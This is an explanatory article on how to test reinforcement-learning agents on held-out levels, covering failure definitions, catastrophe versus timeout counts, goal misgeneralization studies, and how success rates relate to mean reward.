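# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents on held-out environments

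## Agents, levels and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, walk on simulated legs and steer robots.

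An agent's score in its training environment is easy to get, but it measures less than people tend to assume. Anyone who wants to use the agent has to know how often it fails in new environments, how badly, and under which conditions, and robustness testing is meant to measure this.

### One maze, one episode

A five-by-five gridworld is enough to explain nearly all the vocabulary. One cell holds the agent, another the goal, and another a patch of lava. At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the grid, and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal earns +1, stepping into the lava earns −1, and every other step earns 0. The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal, steps into the lava or has taken 50 steps. The grid size, rewards and step limit match those in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos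 and colleagues, 2019).

An episode is one attempt, from reset to end. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into moves, and it is now usually a neural network. Training keeps changing the policy, but the robustness tests described here freeze it so that the agent learns nothing more. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this the zero-shot setting in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

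The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. In the maze it can only be +1, −1 or 0. Many papers discount it, which means that they shrink each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

where T is the number of steps in the episode. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on step 6 gets 0.99⁵, about 0.95, and one that wanders and arrives on step 30 gets 0.99²⁹, about 0.75. Both solved the maze. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, add a warning: where the discount is only a device inside the learning algorithm and no part of the task, the score to report is the undiscounted return.

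The time limit ends an episode regardless of where the agent is. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for environments, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached (goal or lava), from truncation, which happens when time runs out. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. Newer interfaces such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) return a separate flag for each, and a tester should log both. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a limit is sometimes part of the task, as for a robot with one minute to deliver something, and sometimes only a way to give the agent more varied experience in training.

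Moving the lava one cell to the left gives a different maze with the same rules. Each such arrangement is a level. The agent, goal and lava can be placed on the floor in 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways, so this tiny environment has 13,800 levels. A generator usually builds the level from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same floor. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) uses the same idea on a larger scale in its RandomMazes environment, where the generator draws a side length between 3 and 25 cells and the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch around itself.

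The rule for drawing levels is the level distribution. "All 13,800 arrangements equally likely" is one such rule, and "lava always next to the goal" is another. An agent has no failure rate on mazes as such, only a failure rate under some level distribution, and the same agent can have a very different one under another. Kirk and colleagues write a level's description as a context c, which stays fixed for the whole episode, and the distribution as p(c). The agent's expected return is then an average over levels:

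R(π) = E over c drawn from p(c) of [ R(π, c) ]

Here π is the policy and R(π, c) is its expected return on the level c.

### Training levels and test levels

Someone who trains a program to recognise cats in photographs keeps some photographs out of training and scores the program on those, because a program that had merely memorised the answers would score perfectly on the photographs it was trained on. Kenton and colleagues split environments into training and test sets in the same way. In the maze, a tester might draw 200 levels for training and 1,000 different ones for the test, and make sure that the agent never meets any of the 1,000 before the test. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) split their mazes this way in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using separate pools of level seeds for training and testing.

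The same scheme works when levels differ in physics instead of layout. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) defines one distribution over physical parameters such as gravity and friction for training and another for evaluation. The two distributions can be the same or different, and a good test score is stronger evidence of robustness, or at least a different kind of evidence, when they differ.

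Reinforcement-learning research went without held-out test environments for a long time. Cobbe and colleagues complained in 2018 that the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing.

An agent could get a perfect training score without knowing anything about lava. It could store a picture of each of the 200 training floors with a list of moves that reaches the goal, then look up the picture on each training level, replay the moves and collect +1. Those 200 levels are about 1.4 percent of the 13,800 levels, and the agent would have no stored moves for the rest. An agent that had learned to find the goal and walk around the lava would also get a perfect training score, so we cannot use that score to tell the two agents apart.

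What a neural network learns may lie anywhere between memorising the training levels and understanding the task. Rewards in training depend only on behaviour on the training levels, so a policy that memorises them and a policy that understands the task are equally good solutions to the training problem. Zhang and colleagues note that in a fully predictable environment, an agent can even get a high score by following a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

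Many papers report the difference between the two scores, the generalisation gap:

gap = R(π) on training levels − R(π) on test levels

An agent with an average return of 1.00 on training levels and 0.70 on test levels has a gap of 0.30. The gap is useful but easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent moving at random does equally badly on both sets and so has a gap of zero, and that an easier test set can shrink the gap even if the agent hasn't improved. They recommend looking at test performance first and treating the gap as a supplementary measure.

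### Robust to what?

NIST, the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances vary. A tester using this definition has to specify which circumstances vary. For a reinforcement-learning agent, there are four main kinds of change.

The level can change, such as when the lava moves. The dynamics can change so that the floor is slippery and one move in ten goes sideways. The observations can change so that the picture is noisy or shows the lava one cell away from where it is. If there are other agents, they can change too, such as when a second walker starts blocking the way to the goal.

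*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a test suite built around a similar list. It can corrupt what the agent observes, alter the agent's chosen action before it is executed, or change the environment itself, for example by lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5 or adding wind. In one task, a second robot arm obstructs the one being tested. Each disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode or at some other interval. It can also be random or adversarial, which matters as much as what it affects. Random noise in the image will occasionally hide the lava, while an adversary will hide it exactly when the agent is beside it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies the whole field of robust reinforcement learning by what is perturbed and how hostile the perturbation is.

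The boundaries between the kinds of change depend partly on how the tester chooses to describe the environment. If the floor is equally slippery throughout an episode, the tester can include its slipperiness in the level's description, along with the position of the lava. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines a level broadly enough to allow this, since the level's parameters determine both how the environment responds and what the agent observes. A shove at step 12 is different because it happens during the episode. Other agents can be treated mathematically as part of the dynamics, but Kirk and colleagues leave them out of their survey because the methods for dealing with them are so different.

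A tester cannot infer one kind of robustness from another. An agent may handle any floor layout and still move into the lava once the floor is slippery. A claim that an agent is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change, the range of change, and the measure of performance that is supposed to hold up.

### Average, worst levels, serious failures

An agent's performance on unseen levels can mean at least three things: its average performance, its performance on the levels where it does worst, or its probability of a serious failure, such as ending up in the lava.

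Suppose a tester runs three agents on 1,000 unseen levels, with many episodes on each. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | What happens | Average success | Success on its worst 100 levels | Episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On every level, 90% of episodes reach the goal and 10% time out | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| B | Always reaches the goal on 900 levels, always times out on the other 100 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
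| C | On every level, 90% of episodes reach the goal and 10% end in lava | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A report that gave only the average would rank the agents equal. For a delivery robot that can try again, A is fine, but B is inconvenient because it will never reach some places, however often it tries. If the lava stands for a staircase, C is the one to avoid.

Rutherford and colleagues argue for looking at the levels where an agent does worst. They sample a large number of solvable mazes and report the success rate on the agent's worst few percent, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), rather than averaging over a handful of hand-designed mazes. The mazes need to be solvable because every agent fails when a wall seals off the goal, and that failure is no evidence against any of them. This is one reason some researchers prefer regret, the shortfall from the best return any agent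 could get on a level.

The probability of a serious failure is also an average, but the event being counted is different and usually rarer. People often confuse this probability with whether a serious failure can happen at all. Stanford AI Lab lists three separate goals for testing a system against disturbances: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, divides the work in the same way. An attacker, meaning a procedure that searches for levels or disturbances that make the agent fail, might find a death in the lava within a minute. That would show that such a death is possible, but not whether it happens once in ten episodes or once in ten million.

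### Three sources of variation

If an agent dies in 8 of 1,000 test episodes, repeating the whole test will probably give a different count, for reasons that should be distinguished.

One is the training run. Training again with the same algorithm and a different random seed produces a different agent, because the network starts from different random weights and then meets different experience. Patterson and colleagues compare this to rats in a laboratory maze, where the agent is one rat and the algorithm with all its settings fixed is the subspecies. Someone about to deploy a particular agent should test that agent, and how other training runs turned out hardly matters. But a claim that an algorithm produces robust agents requires many training runs, whichever of the three questions it addresses. Testing on ten thousand levels doesn't make up for training only once, because it still measures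 only one agent.

The probability that agent π fails on level ℓ, written p(π, ℓ), also varies between levels. The failure rate is the average of p(π, ℓ) over the level distribution, so any estimate of it depends on which test levels happen to be drawn. When the question is about the worst levels, the tester wants to measure this variation itself.

An agent's results can also vary by chance within a single level. On a slippery floor, or with a policy that picks its moves partly at random, the same agent can survive a level once and die on it the next time. If the floor and policy are both fully predictable, every repeat is identical. In a simulator, a seed often controls this randomness too, but Kirk and colleagues keep it separate from the level's description because nobody can set it in the real world. This randomness matters most for the probability of a serious failure, since an agent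 that gets through a level safely once may still fail on another attempt.

The number of episodes per level also determines whether an evaluation can identify the worst levels. If agents A and B each play one episode on each of the 1,000 levels, both will show roughly 900 successes and 100 time-outs, so the results will not distinguish them. With ten episodes per level, A's time-outs are scattered across the levels, while B times out in all ten episodes on 100 of them.

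Published schemes do not always make these distinctions in the same way. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separate variation across training runs from variation across repeated attempts by one fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies their measures to agents that defend computer networks. Their scheme has no separate category for levels. If the environment builds a new level for each attempt, the spread across attempts mixes differences between levels with chance, and a tester has to repeat levels deliberately to separate the two. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) identify the learning algorithm, the learned policy and the environment as sources of randomness, and argue for reporting the whole distribution of scores instead of a single figure.

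### The order of the work

The stages of a test depend on one another, so their order matters. The tester first defines failure, which may cover only deaths in lava or time-outs as well. The tester then decides whether to count failures per episode or per step. An agent that dies once in 100 episodes of ten steps each also dies once in 1,000 steps, and a reader who sees only one of these rates may misjudge the other. Next, the tester chooses the test levels and the rule for drawing them, preferably before seeing any results, because it is tempting afterwards to dismiss awkward levels as unrealistic.

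It makes sense to estimate a rate only after that. The tester examines the worst cases last, checking which levels the deaths cluster on and whether a deliberate search can find anything worse. Sometimes this reveals a kind of failure that the original definition missed, such as an agent that never touches the lava but spends half of every episode on the cell next to it. The tester then revises the definition and draws fresh levels for the new count.

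## Deciding what counts as a failure

An episode leaves behind a long log of positions, moves and rewards. To count failures, a tester has to reduce the log to a verdict, and the simplest verdict is a single digit called the failure indicator:

F(τ) = 1 if episode τ ends in failure, 0 otherwise

Here τ (tau) stands for everything that happened in the episode. Averaging F over repeated episodes on one level ℓ estimates the failure probability p(π, ℓ), and averaging F over levels drawn from the level distribution estimates the failure rate.

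Most of the difficulty in measuring a failure rate is in deciding which outcomes count as failures. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 unseen mazes, reaches the goal in 920, runs out of time in 70 and steps into lava in 10. Its failure rate is 8 percent if timeouts and lava both count as failures, but 1 percent if only lava does.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, Song and Schneider (2022) define failure broadly, as exhausting a user-set resource budget before achieving the goal. Their examples are a walking robot that falls before reaching its target, a wheeled robot that crashes into a stationary object, and a robot arm that has collected too little reward after a certain number of steps. The arm may only have been slow, but it counts as a failure just as the crashed robot does. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe robustness more narrowly, as the probability of avoiding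 irreversible and catastrophic states such as collisions, and by that standard the slow arm would not fail. They also used a narrow criterion in their experiments with two simulated legged robots, where a robot failed if the load it carried touched the ground. Comparing failure rates therefore requires knowing the criterion used on each task, because a general definition can cover several.

### Success criteria in practice

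Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on six standard control tasks while varying physical parameters such as mass, length and friction. They ran 1,000 test episodes for most of their agents and reported the percentage that met these criteria:

| Task | What counts as success | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: keep a pole upright on a moving cart | Balance for at least 195 steps | 200 |
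| MountainCar: drive a car up a hill | Reach the top within 110 steps | 200 |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-link pendulum | Reach the required height within 80 steps | 500 |
| Pendulum: hold a pendulum vertical | Stay within π/3 radians (60 degrees) of vertical for the last 100 steps | 200 |
| HalfCheetah and Hopper: walk on two legs or hop on one | Cover 20 metres | 1,000 |

The criteria for the first three tasks follow OpenAI Gym's definitions of success. Packer and colleagues preferred a yes-or-no criterion to average reward partly because it doesn't depend on reward shaping. It also keeps its meaning when the physics change. A heavier torso changes how much energy a simulated robot uses, and so changes its reward, but the robot still has to travel 20 metres to succeed.

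The table also shows why a tester cannot identify failures from the flags the software returns at the end of an episode. Running out of time is the best possible result in CartPole, because the pole never fell, but in MountainCar it means the car never got up the hill. A CartPole episode that ends early because the pole topples at step 197 still counts as a success. In Pendulum, success depends on the angle during the second half of the episode, so the tester has to log the angle at every step.

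Packer and colleagues kept the same criteria when they changed the physics. This makes the results easy to compare, but the 110-step limit is harder to meet with a heavy car and a weak engine than with a light car and a strong engine, and in some settings it may be impossible for any agent.

### Catastrophes and timeouts

A single digit cannot show whether the agent was slow or dead. The usual remedy is to sort each episode into one of three outcomes: success, harmless failure or catastrophe. The three rates add up to one:

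success rate + harmless failure rate + catastrophe rate = 1

The three rates for the agent in the 1,000 mazes are 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Lava ends the episode in these mazes, so no episode can be both a success and a catastrophe. Other tasks need a rule for episodes that are both. If a delivery robot knocks somebody over and then delivers the parcel, the sensible rule is to record a catastrophe, and the tester should write that rule down before testing.

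In their 2019 experiments, Kenton and colleagues called a timeout an acceptable failure and a step into the lava an unacceptable one. They plotted the share of unseen levels that the agent solved, and the share that ended in catastrophe, against the number of training levels. In the easier version of their five-by-five mazes, the agent saw the whole map. In the harder version, it saw only a three-by-three patch and uncovered the rest as it moved, so it might have to search for the goal.

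The baseline agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each possible move so that the agent can take the move with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues trained nine copies of it from different random seeds. They trained all their agents until they stopped improving on the training levels. The DQN still walked into lava on unseen mazes, even after training on 1,000 levels. None of the agents solved every unseen maze, and when they failed, they often walked into lava instead of harmlessly running out of time.

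One modification was an ensemble, which averages the estimates of nine separately trained networks. In one maze that the paper shows in detail, one of the networks would have sent the agent left into the lava, but the average did not.

Kenton and colleagues also added a blocker, a second network that predicts whether a move will lead to a catastrophe. They stored every situation and move from the agent's training, labelled by whether a catastrophe had followed, and afterwards trained the blocker on this data. At test time, the blocker checks the agent's preferred move. If the predicted probability of catastrophe is above a threshold, the agent has to try its next-best move, and so on. If no move passes, the episode stops. The agent has then neither solved the maze nor caused a catastrophe, so a record that separates successes, harmless failures and catastrophes should count the episode as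 a harmless failure.

Most of the modified agents ended up in lava less often than the plain DQN. But with more than 100 training levels, the agent with the blocker solved fewer unseen mazes than the agent without it. Kenton and colleagues think the blocker may have been over-cautious and rejected safe moves. The agent with the blocker would therefore rank lower if a tester recorded only successes, but higher if the tester recorded only lava. Agents that could see the whole map solved more mazes than agents that saw only the small patch, but ended up in lava about as often.

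The second environment was CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues simplified it by removing every obstacle except lava. The agent received +5 for reaching the coin and −5 for either falling into the lava or using up its 1,000 steps. The researchers couldn't tell the two failures apart from the average reward, so they had to count lava deaths separately.

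In CoinRun, they trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm. They combined the five agents by majority vote or by averaging their preferences over moves. Neither method did much better than a single agent on levels solved or on catastrophes, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did worse than the baseline. They did not try the blocker in this environment.

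Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the mazes, the fatal move comes one step before the catastrophe. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it cannot change course in mid-air. A blocker like the one in the mazes would probably do poorly here too, since it detects only moves that lead to catastrophe immediately.

They also tried using the ensemble as an alarm, so that a human could step in before a catastrophe. Each of the five agents had learned to estimate its future return, and the alarm used the mean and spread of the five estimates to predict whether a catastrophe was about to happen. On 1,000 unseen levels, for agents trained on only 10 levels, including the spread improved predictions one step ahead, which leaves a human very little time to act. The spread helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less for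 agents trained on more levels.

These experiments are old, and their failure rates don't show how often a current agent would fall into lava. The recording method is still sound, but later studies don't always follow it. The next experiment, also in CoinRun, groups agents that die with agents that get stuck, because it was designed to distinguish both from another outcome.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

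Agents that die, get stuck or run out of time have failed through lack of skill. An agent can also act skilfully on new levels but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralization and contrasts it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

Their main test used a version of CoinRun with enemies and other obstacles. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. On the test levels, they put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents dodged the obstacles as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Throughout training, "go right" had earned the same reward as "get the coin".

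Suppose a tester runs 1,000 such episodes. The agent collects the coin in 300, reaches the end without it in 550, dies in 100 and gets stuck halfway in 50 (the numbers are invented). If the criterion is "finishes the level alive", which would have worked in training, the failure rate is 15 percent and doesn't show that the agent often misses the coin. If the criterion is "collects the coin", the failure rate is 70 percent, but this figure combines episodes in which the agent reached the end without the coin with those in which it died or got stuck. The tester can separate them by also recording whether the agent died and how far it got in each episode.

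Langosco and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure on different levels and reported them separately. They counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, and missed coins on levels where the coin had moved. The two percentages are therefore not shares of one total and should not be added.

They also needed a baseline, since an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. They made the coin invisible and measured how often the agent still hit it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end hit the visible coin somewhat more often than the invisible one, so they weren't ignoring it completely. Putting the coin in a random place on just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it.

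You can't tell from a low score on the intended task which other goal the agent is following. "Go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit what the agents did, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to tell these goals apart. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal, although it navigated the maze without much trouble.

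Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally. It occurs when an agent gets low reward on the new levels and its behaviour is more probable under a model of something pursuing a goal than under a model of something merely reacting to what is in front of it. They tested this definition on artificial paths through a gridworld and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

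Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use a more practical check in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They score the agent on the intended reward and on a second reward, never used in training, for the wrong goal they suspect it is pursuing. If the agent does badly on the first and well on the second, it is competent but pursuing the wrong goal. If it does badly on both, it probably can't handle the level.

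Their study used three tasks on 13-by-13 grids, in which a simulated mouse has up to 128 steps:

- In the first task the mouse has to find cheese, which is usually in the top left corner during training. The suspected wrong goal is to go to the corner.
- In the second the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to go to the dish.
- In the third the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that hoards keys wastes time.

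Logging timeouts would be a poor way to find these failures. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there runs out of time, but taking the dish ends the episode at once, whether or not the cheese is on it. In the third task, a criterion such as "all chests opened" would count a run as a success even if the mouse went far out of its way for keys it didn't need.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels on which the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They tested every agent on 256 levels of this kind. Agents trained in the standard way, on levels drawn at random from the mix, pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until these levels made up about 10 percent of training. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The agents that pursued the wrong goal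 still scored well on ordinary levels, so a test set resembling the training set would have missed the failure.

The alternative was to train more often on levels with high estimated regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the corner task, every version of this method generalised correctly when 1 percent of levels were revealing. The strongest version also made small random edits to its stored levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, which it could do because the mazes are small enough to solve by computer. It generalised correctly in all three tasks at every non-zero share of revealing levels tested, even 1 in 100,000. When the same method instead estimated the best return from the agent's highest score so far on a level, it did worse than ordinary random training in the key task. The agent rarely gets high scores by luck on that task's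 revealing levels, so the estimates were unreliable.

None of these percentages is a general threshold. The 2 percent that made such a difference in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these three tasks. To provoke a clearer failure in the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's position six times in the agent's observations and gave the cheese's position only once. Some test levels were also impossible to solve, so even a perfect agent would have scored below the maximum. A tester can reuse the design but has to find levels that reveal a wrong goal in their own task, which means guessing in advance what wrong goal the agent might have learned.

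### Moving the threshold

Many criteria contain a number that somebody chose, and the failure rate can depend heavily on that number. An Acrobot agent that always needs 81 steps has a failure rate of 100 percent under the criterion that Packer and colleagues used, but its failure rate would be zero if the criterion allowed the full 500 steps.

How failure is defined can also change which agent looks better. In another invented example, two agents each play 1,000 episodes of MountainCar. Agent D reaches the top within 110 steps in 880 episodes, within 130 steps in 900, and within 200 steps in 905. Agent E drives more slowly and reaches the top within the same limits in 700, 930 and 990 episodes.

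| Steps allowed to reach the top | Failure rate of D | Failure rate of E |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 12% | 30% |
| 130 | 10% | 7% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 1% |

With a limit of 110 steps, D looks much more reliable than E. At 130 steps E is slightly ahead, and at 200 steps E fails about a tenth as often as D. All six figures come from the same 2,000 episodes. Someone who has seen them and wants D to win can easily find a reason to call 110 steps the natural limit.

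This is why the tester has to choose the criterion before running the test, and should base it on the job the agent is meant to do. A limit of 110 steps may be a real requirement if the car blocks a road until it reaches the top, but it is arbitrary if nobody is waiting. The tester should define catastrophes with the same care, since "collision" might mean any contact or only contact above a certain speed.

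The written criterion should also specify how to classify episodes that a blocker or a human stops early. Excluding them would make a cautious agent look better than it is, because it would remove the levels on which the agent couldn't find an acceptable move.

The raw quantities behind each verdict, such as the arrival step, the final position and the speed at impact, are still worth storing. A reader with a stricter deadline can then calculate the failure rate for that deadline without running the agent again. The tester can also publish failure rates at other thresholds, as long as the rate at the threshold chosen in advance remains the main result.

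## How failure rate relates to reward

Most papers on reinforcement learning report an agent's mean return and leave out its failure rate. Simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose k of N test episodes are failures, so that the failure rate in the sample is p = k/N. Adding up the returns of the successes and the failures separately, then dividing by N, gives:

mean return = (1 − p) × mean return of successes + p × mean return of failures

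For any reward and any yes-or-no definition of failure, the mean return combines the failure rate p, the mean return over failed episodes and the mean return over successful episodes. A reader who knows only the overall mean therefore cannot work out p.

Suppose agent A fails in 5 percent of episodes and earns 100 when it succeeds. Agent B fails in 1 percent and earns 95 when it succeeds. Failures earn 0.

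A: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95

B: 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 0 = 94.05

Agent A has the higher mean return, even though it fails five times as often, because it earns 5 more points per success.

### Putting a price on failure

A has the higher mean reward only because failures earn 0 instead of a negative reward. If each failure instead subtracts c points, the means become 95 − 0.05c for A and 94.05 − 0.01c for B, so B overtakes A when c is greater than 23.75. For example, A leads by 94 to 93.85 with a penalty of 20, and B leads by 93.75 to 93.5 with a penalty of 30.

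If each point represents one euro, the tester can ask whether a failure costs more than €23.75. A late parcel might not, but a robot falling down a staircase certainly would. In most benchmarks, the points don't correspond to anything outside the simulation, so the tester can't make this comparison.

Some researchers choose a penalty for failure anyway. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, reports the success rate alongside a mean completion time in which every failure counts as twice the robot's own mean time on successful attempts. With success rate s and mean successful time t, this penalised time is (2 − s) × t. A robot that succeeds every time in 16 seconds scores 16. A robot that takes only 10 seconds but fails half the time gets a better score of 15, because its faster successes also reduce the penalty for its failures. Readers could still see how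 often it fails from the success rate reported alongside.

### When return and failure rate agree, and when they don't

Failure rate and mean return agree when the agent earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, which researchers call a sparse reward. The mean return is then 1 − p, where p is the failure rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as a return below a threshold when time runs out. In its simplest case, the threshold and the reward for completing the task are both 1.

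In the five-by-five maze, lava earns −1, so the undiscounted mean return is the success rate minus the lava death rate. An agent with 920 successes, 70 timeouts and 10 lava deaths in 1,000 episodes has the same mean return, 0.91, as an agent with 910 successes, 90 timeouts and no lava deaths.

Failure rate and reward can diverge much further when designers add rewards for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. In the video game Overcooked, for example, two chefs make soup together. In the version in *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that process images and text, the chefs earn 10 points for preparing a three-onion soup and another 10 for delivering it. Two soups prepared but not delivered would therefore earn as much as one soup prepared and delivered.

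In one harmless kind of reward shaping, the designer gives each state a number called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds the change in potential to the agent's reward at every step. Without discounting, these additions sum to the final potential minus the starting potential, because everything in between cancels. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, explains that the classical method, introduced by Ng and colleagues in 1999, also sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, so the sum is minus the starting potential whatever the agent did.

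In a maze where the agent starts four cells from the goal, that total is 4. Suppose the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, and the lava is next to the goal. An agent that walks into the lava gets 3 points for moving closer and −1 for dying, so its return is 2. An agent that stays where it started until time runs out gets 0. Dying therefore earns more than timing out under the shaped reward, although it earned less under the original reward.

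*Tev* uses a different kind of shaping. A completed task earns 1 + λ and a failed one earns at most λ for partial progress, so a success always earns more than a failure. But an agent with more successes can still have a lower average reward. If λ is 0.5, an agent that completes 60 percent of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest averages 0.90, while one that completes 50 percent and earns 0.45 on each failure averages 0.975. *Tev* avoids this problem by reporting only the share of tasks completed.

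A small penalty for failure can also let an agent earn more reward while failing more often. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses another version of Overcooked, in which a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 2. An agent that makes one more delivery but has four more collisions still scores 2 points higher. That may be fine in a game where a collision only blocks a move, but not if the collision represents hitting a person.

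Reward scales can also differ between levels. Suppose success earns 10 on half of the test levels and 1,000 on the other half, and failure earns 0. An agent that solves every high-reward level but only 60 percent of the low-reward ones has a mean return of 503 and a failure rate of 20 percent. An agent that solves 98 percent of the high-reward levels and all of the low-reward ones has a lower mean return, 495, but a failure rate of 1 percent. The difference in mean return depends almost entirely on the high-reward levels, even if they matter no more than the others.

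### The case for success rates, and what they leave out

The formula above supports Packer and colleagues' argument that success rates don't depend on reward shaping. Scoring the same recorded episodes with a different reward changes the mean return of successes and of failures, but not p. They also point out that two versions of the same simulated robot task may have different reward functions hidden in their code. That makes returns from the two versions hard to compare, but not success rates.

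The training reward affects what the agent learns, and so how often it succeeds. The success criterion may also depend on reward. For two series of video-game tasks, *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an episode as a success if its return reaches 90 percent of the average that eight methods achieved after training. Changing the reward could change which episodes count as successes, and so could adding a much better ninth method to the average. By contrast, *SOLE-R1* (2026) judges robots by the true state of the environment, using signals that the agent never sees in training. Its criterion counts a robot as successful even if it lifts an object only briefly and then drops it.

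The main objection to success rates is that a yes-or-no outcome discards too much information. If the target is 20 metres, a walking robot that stops after 19.9 metres fails just like one that falls over at once. A robot that brushes against a wall and one that hits it at full speed may each count as one collision. A car that reaches its destination after missing a pedestrian by a centimetre counts as a success.

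*Zeva* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, deals with the lack of detail by reporting a second score. If a task has M stages and the robot completes the first L in order, the episode scores 100 × L/M. Suppose two robots each have a 50 percent success rate on a five-stage task, but one finishes four stages whenever it fails and the other finishes none. Their average scores are 90 and 50.

This score can't replace the success rate, since a robot that always stops after four stages scores 80 without ever finishing the task. The score also measures progress rather than harm, so a tester studying near misses has to record something else, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian in each episode, including successful ones.

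Two robots with the same success rate can fail for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* (2026) examines learned simulators for evaluating robot policies. Across five policies, success rates in the best-matching simulator had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference rates, but the correlation was only 0.46 for planning failures and 0.35 for execution failures. Five policies are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but enough to show that testers should check failure types separately.

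### Unit tests for collaborative agents

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tested agents that play Overcooked with a partner. Their version has no reward shaping, and the team earns 20 points for each soup it serves. They still didn't trust average reward as a measure of robustness, because rare failures barely affect it. Their early tests with human partners were too noisy to be informative without a huge sample.

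Robustness can be measured with unit tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering, where programmers write down unusual inputs together with the correct outputs. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right response is obvious to a human. For example, a partner carrying soup may keep trying to walk through the agent, and the agent should get out of the way. Or the partner may stop moving, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

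The suite contains ten kinds of situation. Five test whether the agent can handle unusual kitchen states, three test whether it can handle different partners, and two require it to remember what its partner has been doing. Knott and colleagues varied the starting positions, ran 50 test episodes on the unit tests and recorded the success rate. For comparison, they measured validation reward, which is the average reward with 20 partners the agent had not trained with. Ten of these were neural networks that imitated human players, and ten were hand-built planning programs.

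The two measures differed most clearly for a training method called diverse starts, which begins episodes from situations that came up in games between humans. It raised unit-test scores for nearly every combination of test category and training partner, but the validation reward stayed the same or fell. Anyone relying on the validation reward would have concluded that the method was useless or harmful.

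But the two measures sometimes agreed. Training with many imitation partners instead of one improved both, while training with many planning partners generally had no effect on either or made both worse. A mixture of the two kinds of partner gave about the same test scores as imitation partners alone, but a much higher validation reward. Knott and colleagues think the reward was higher because the validation partners were the same kind of mixture.

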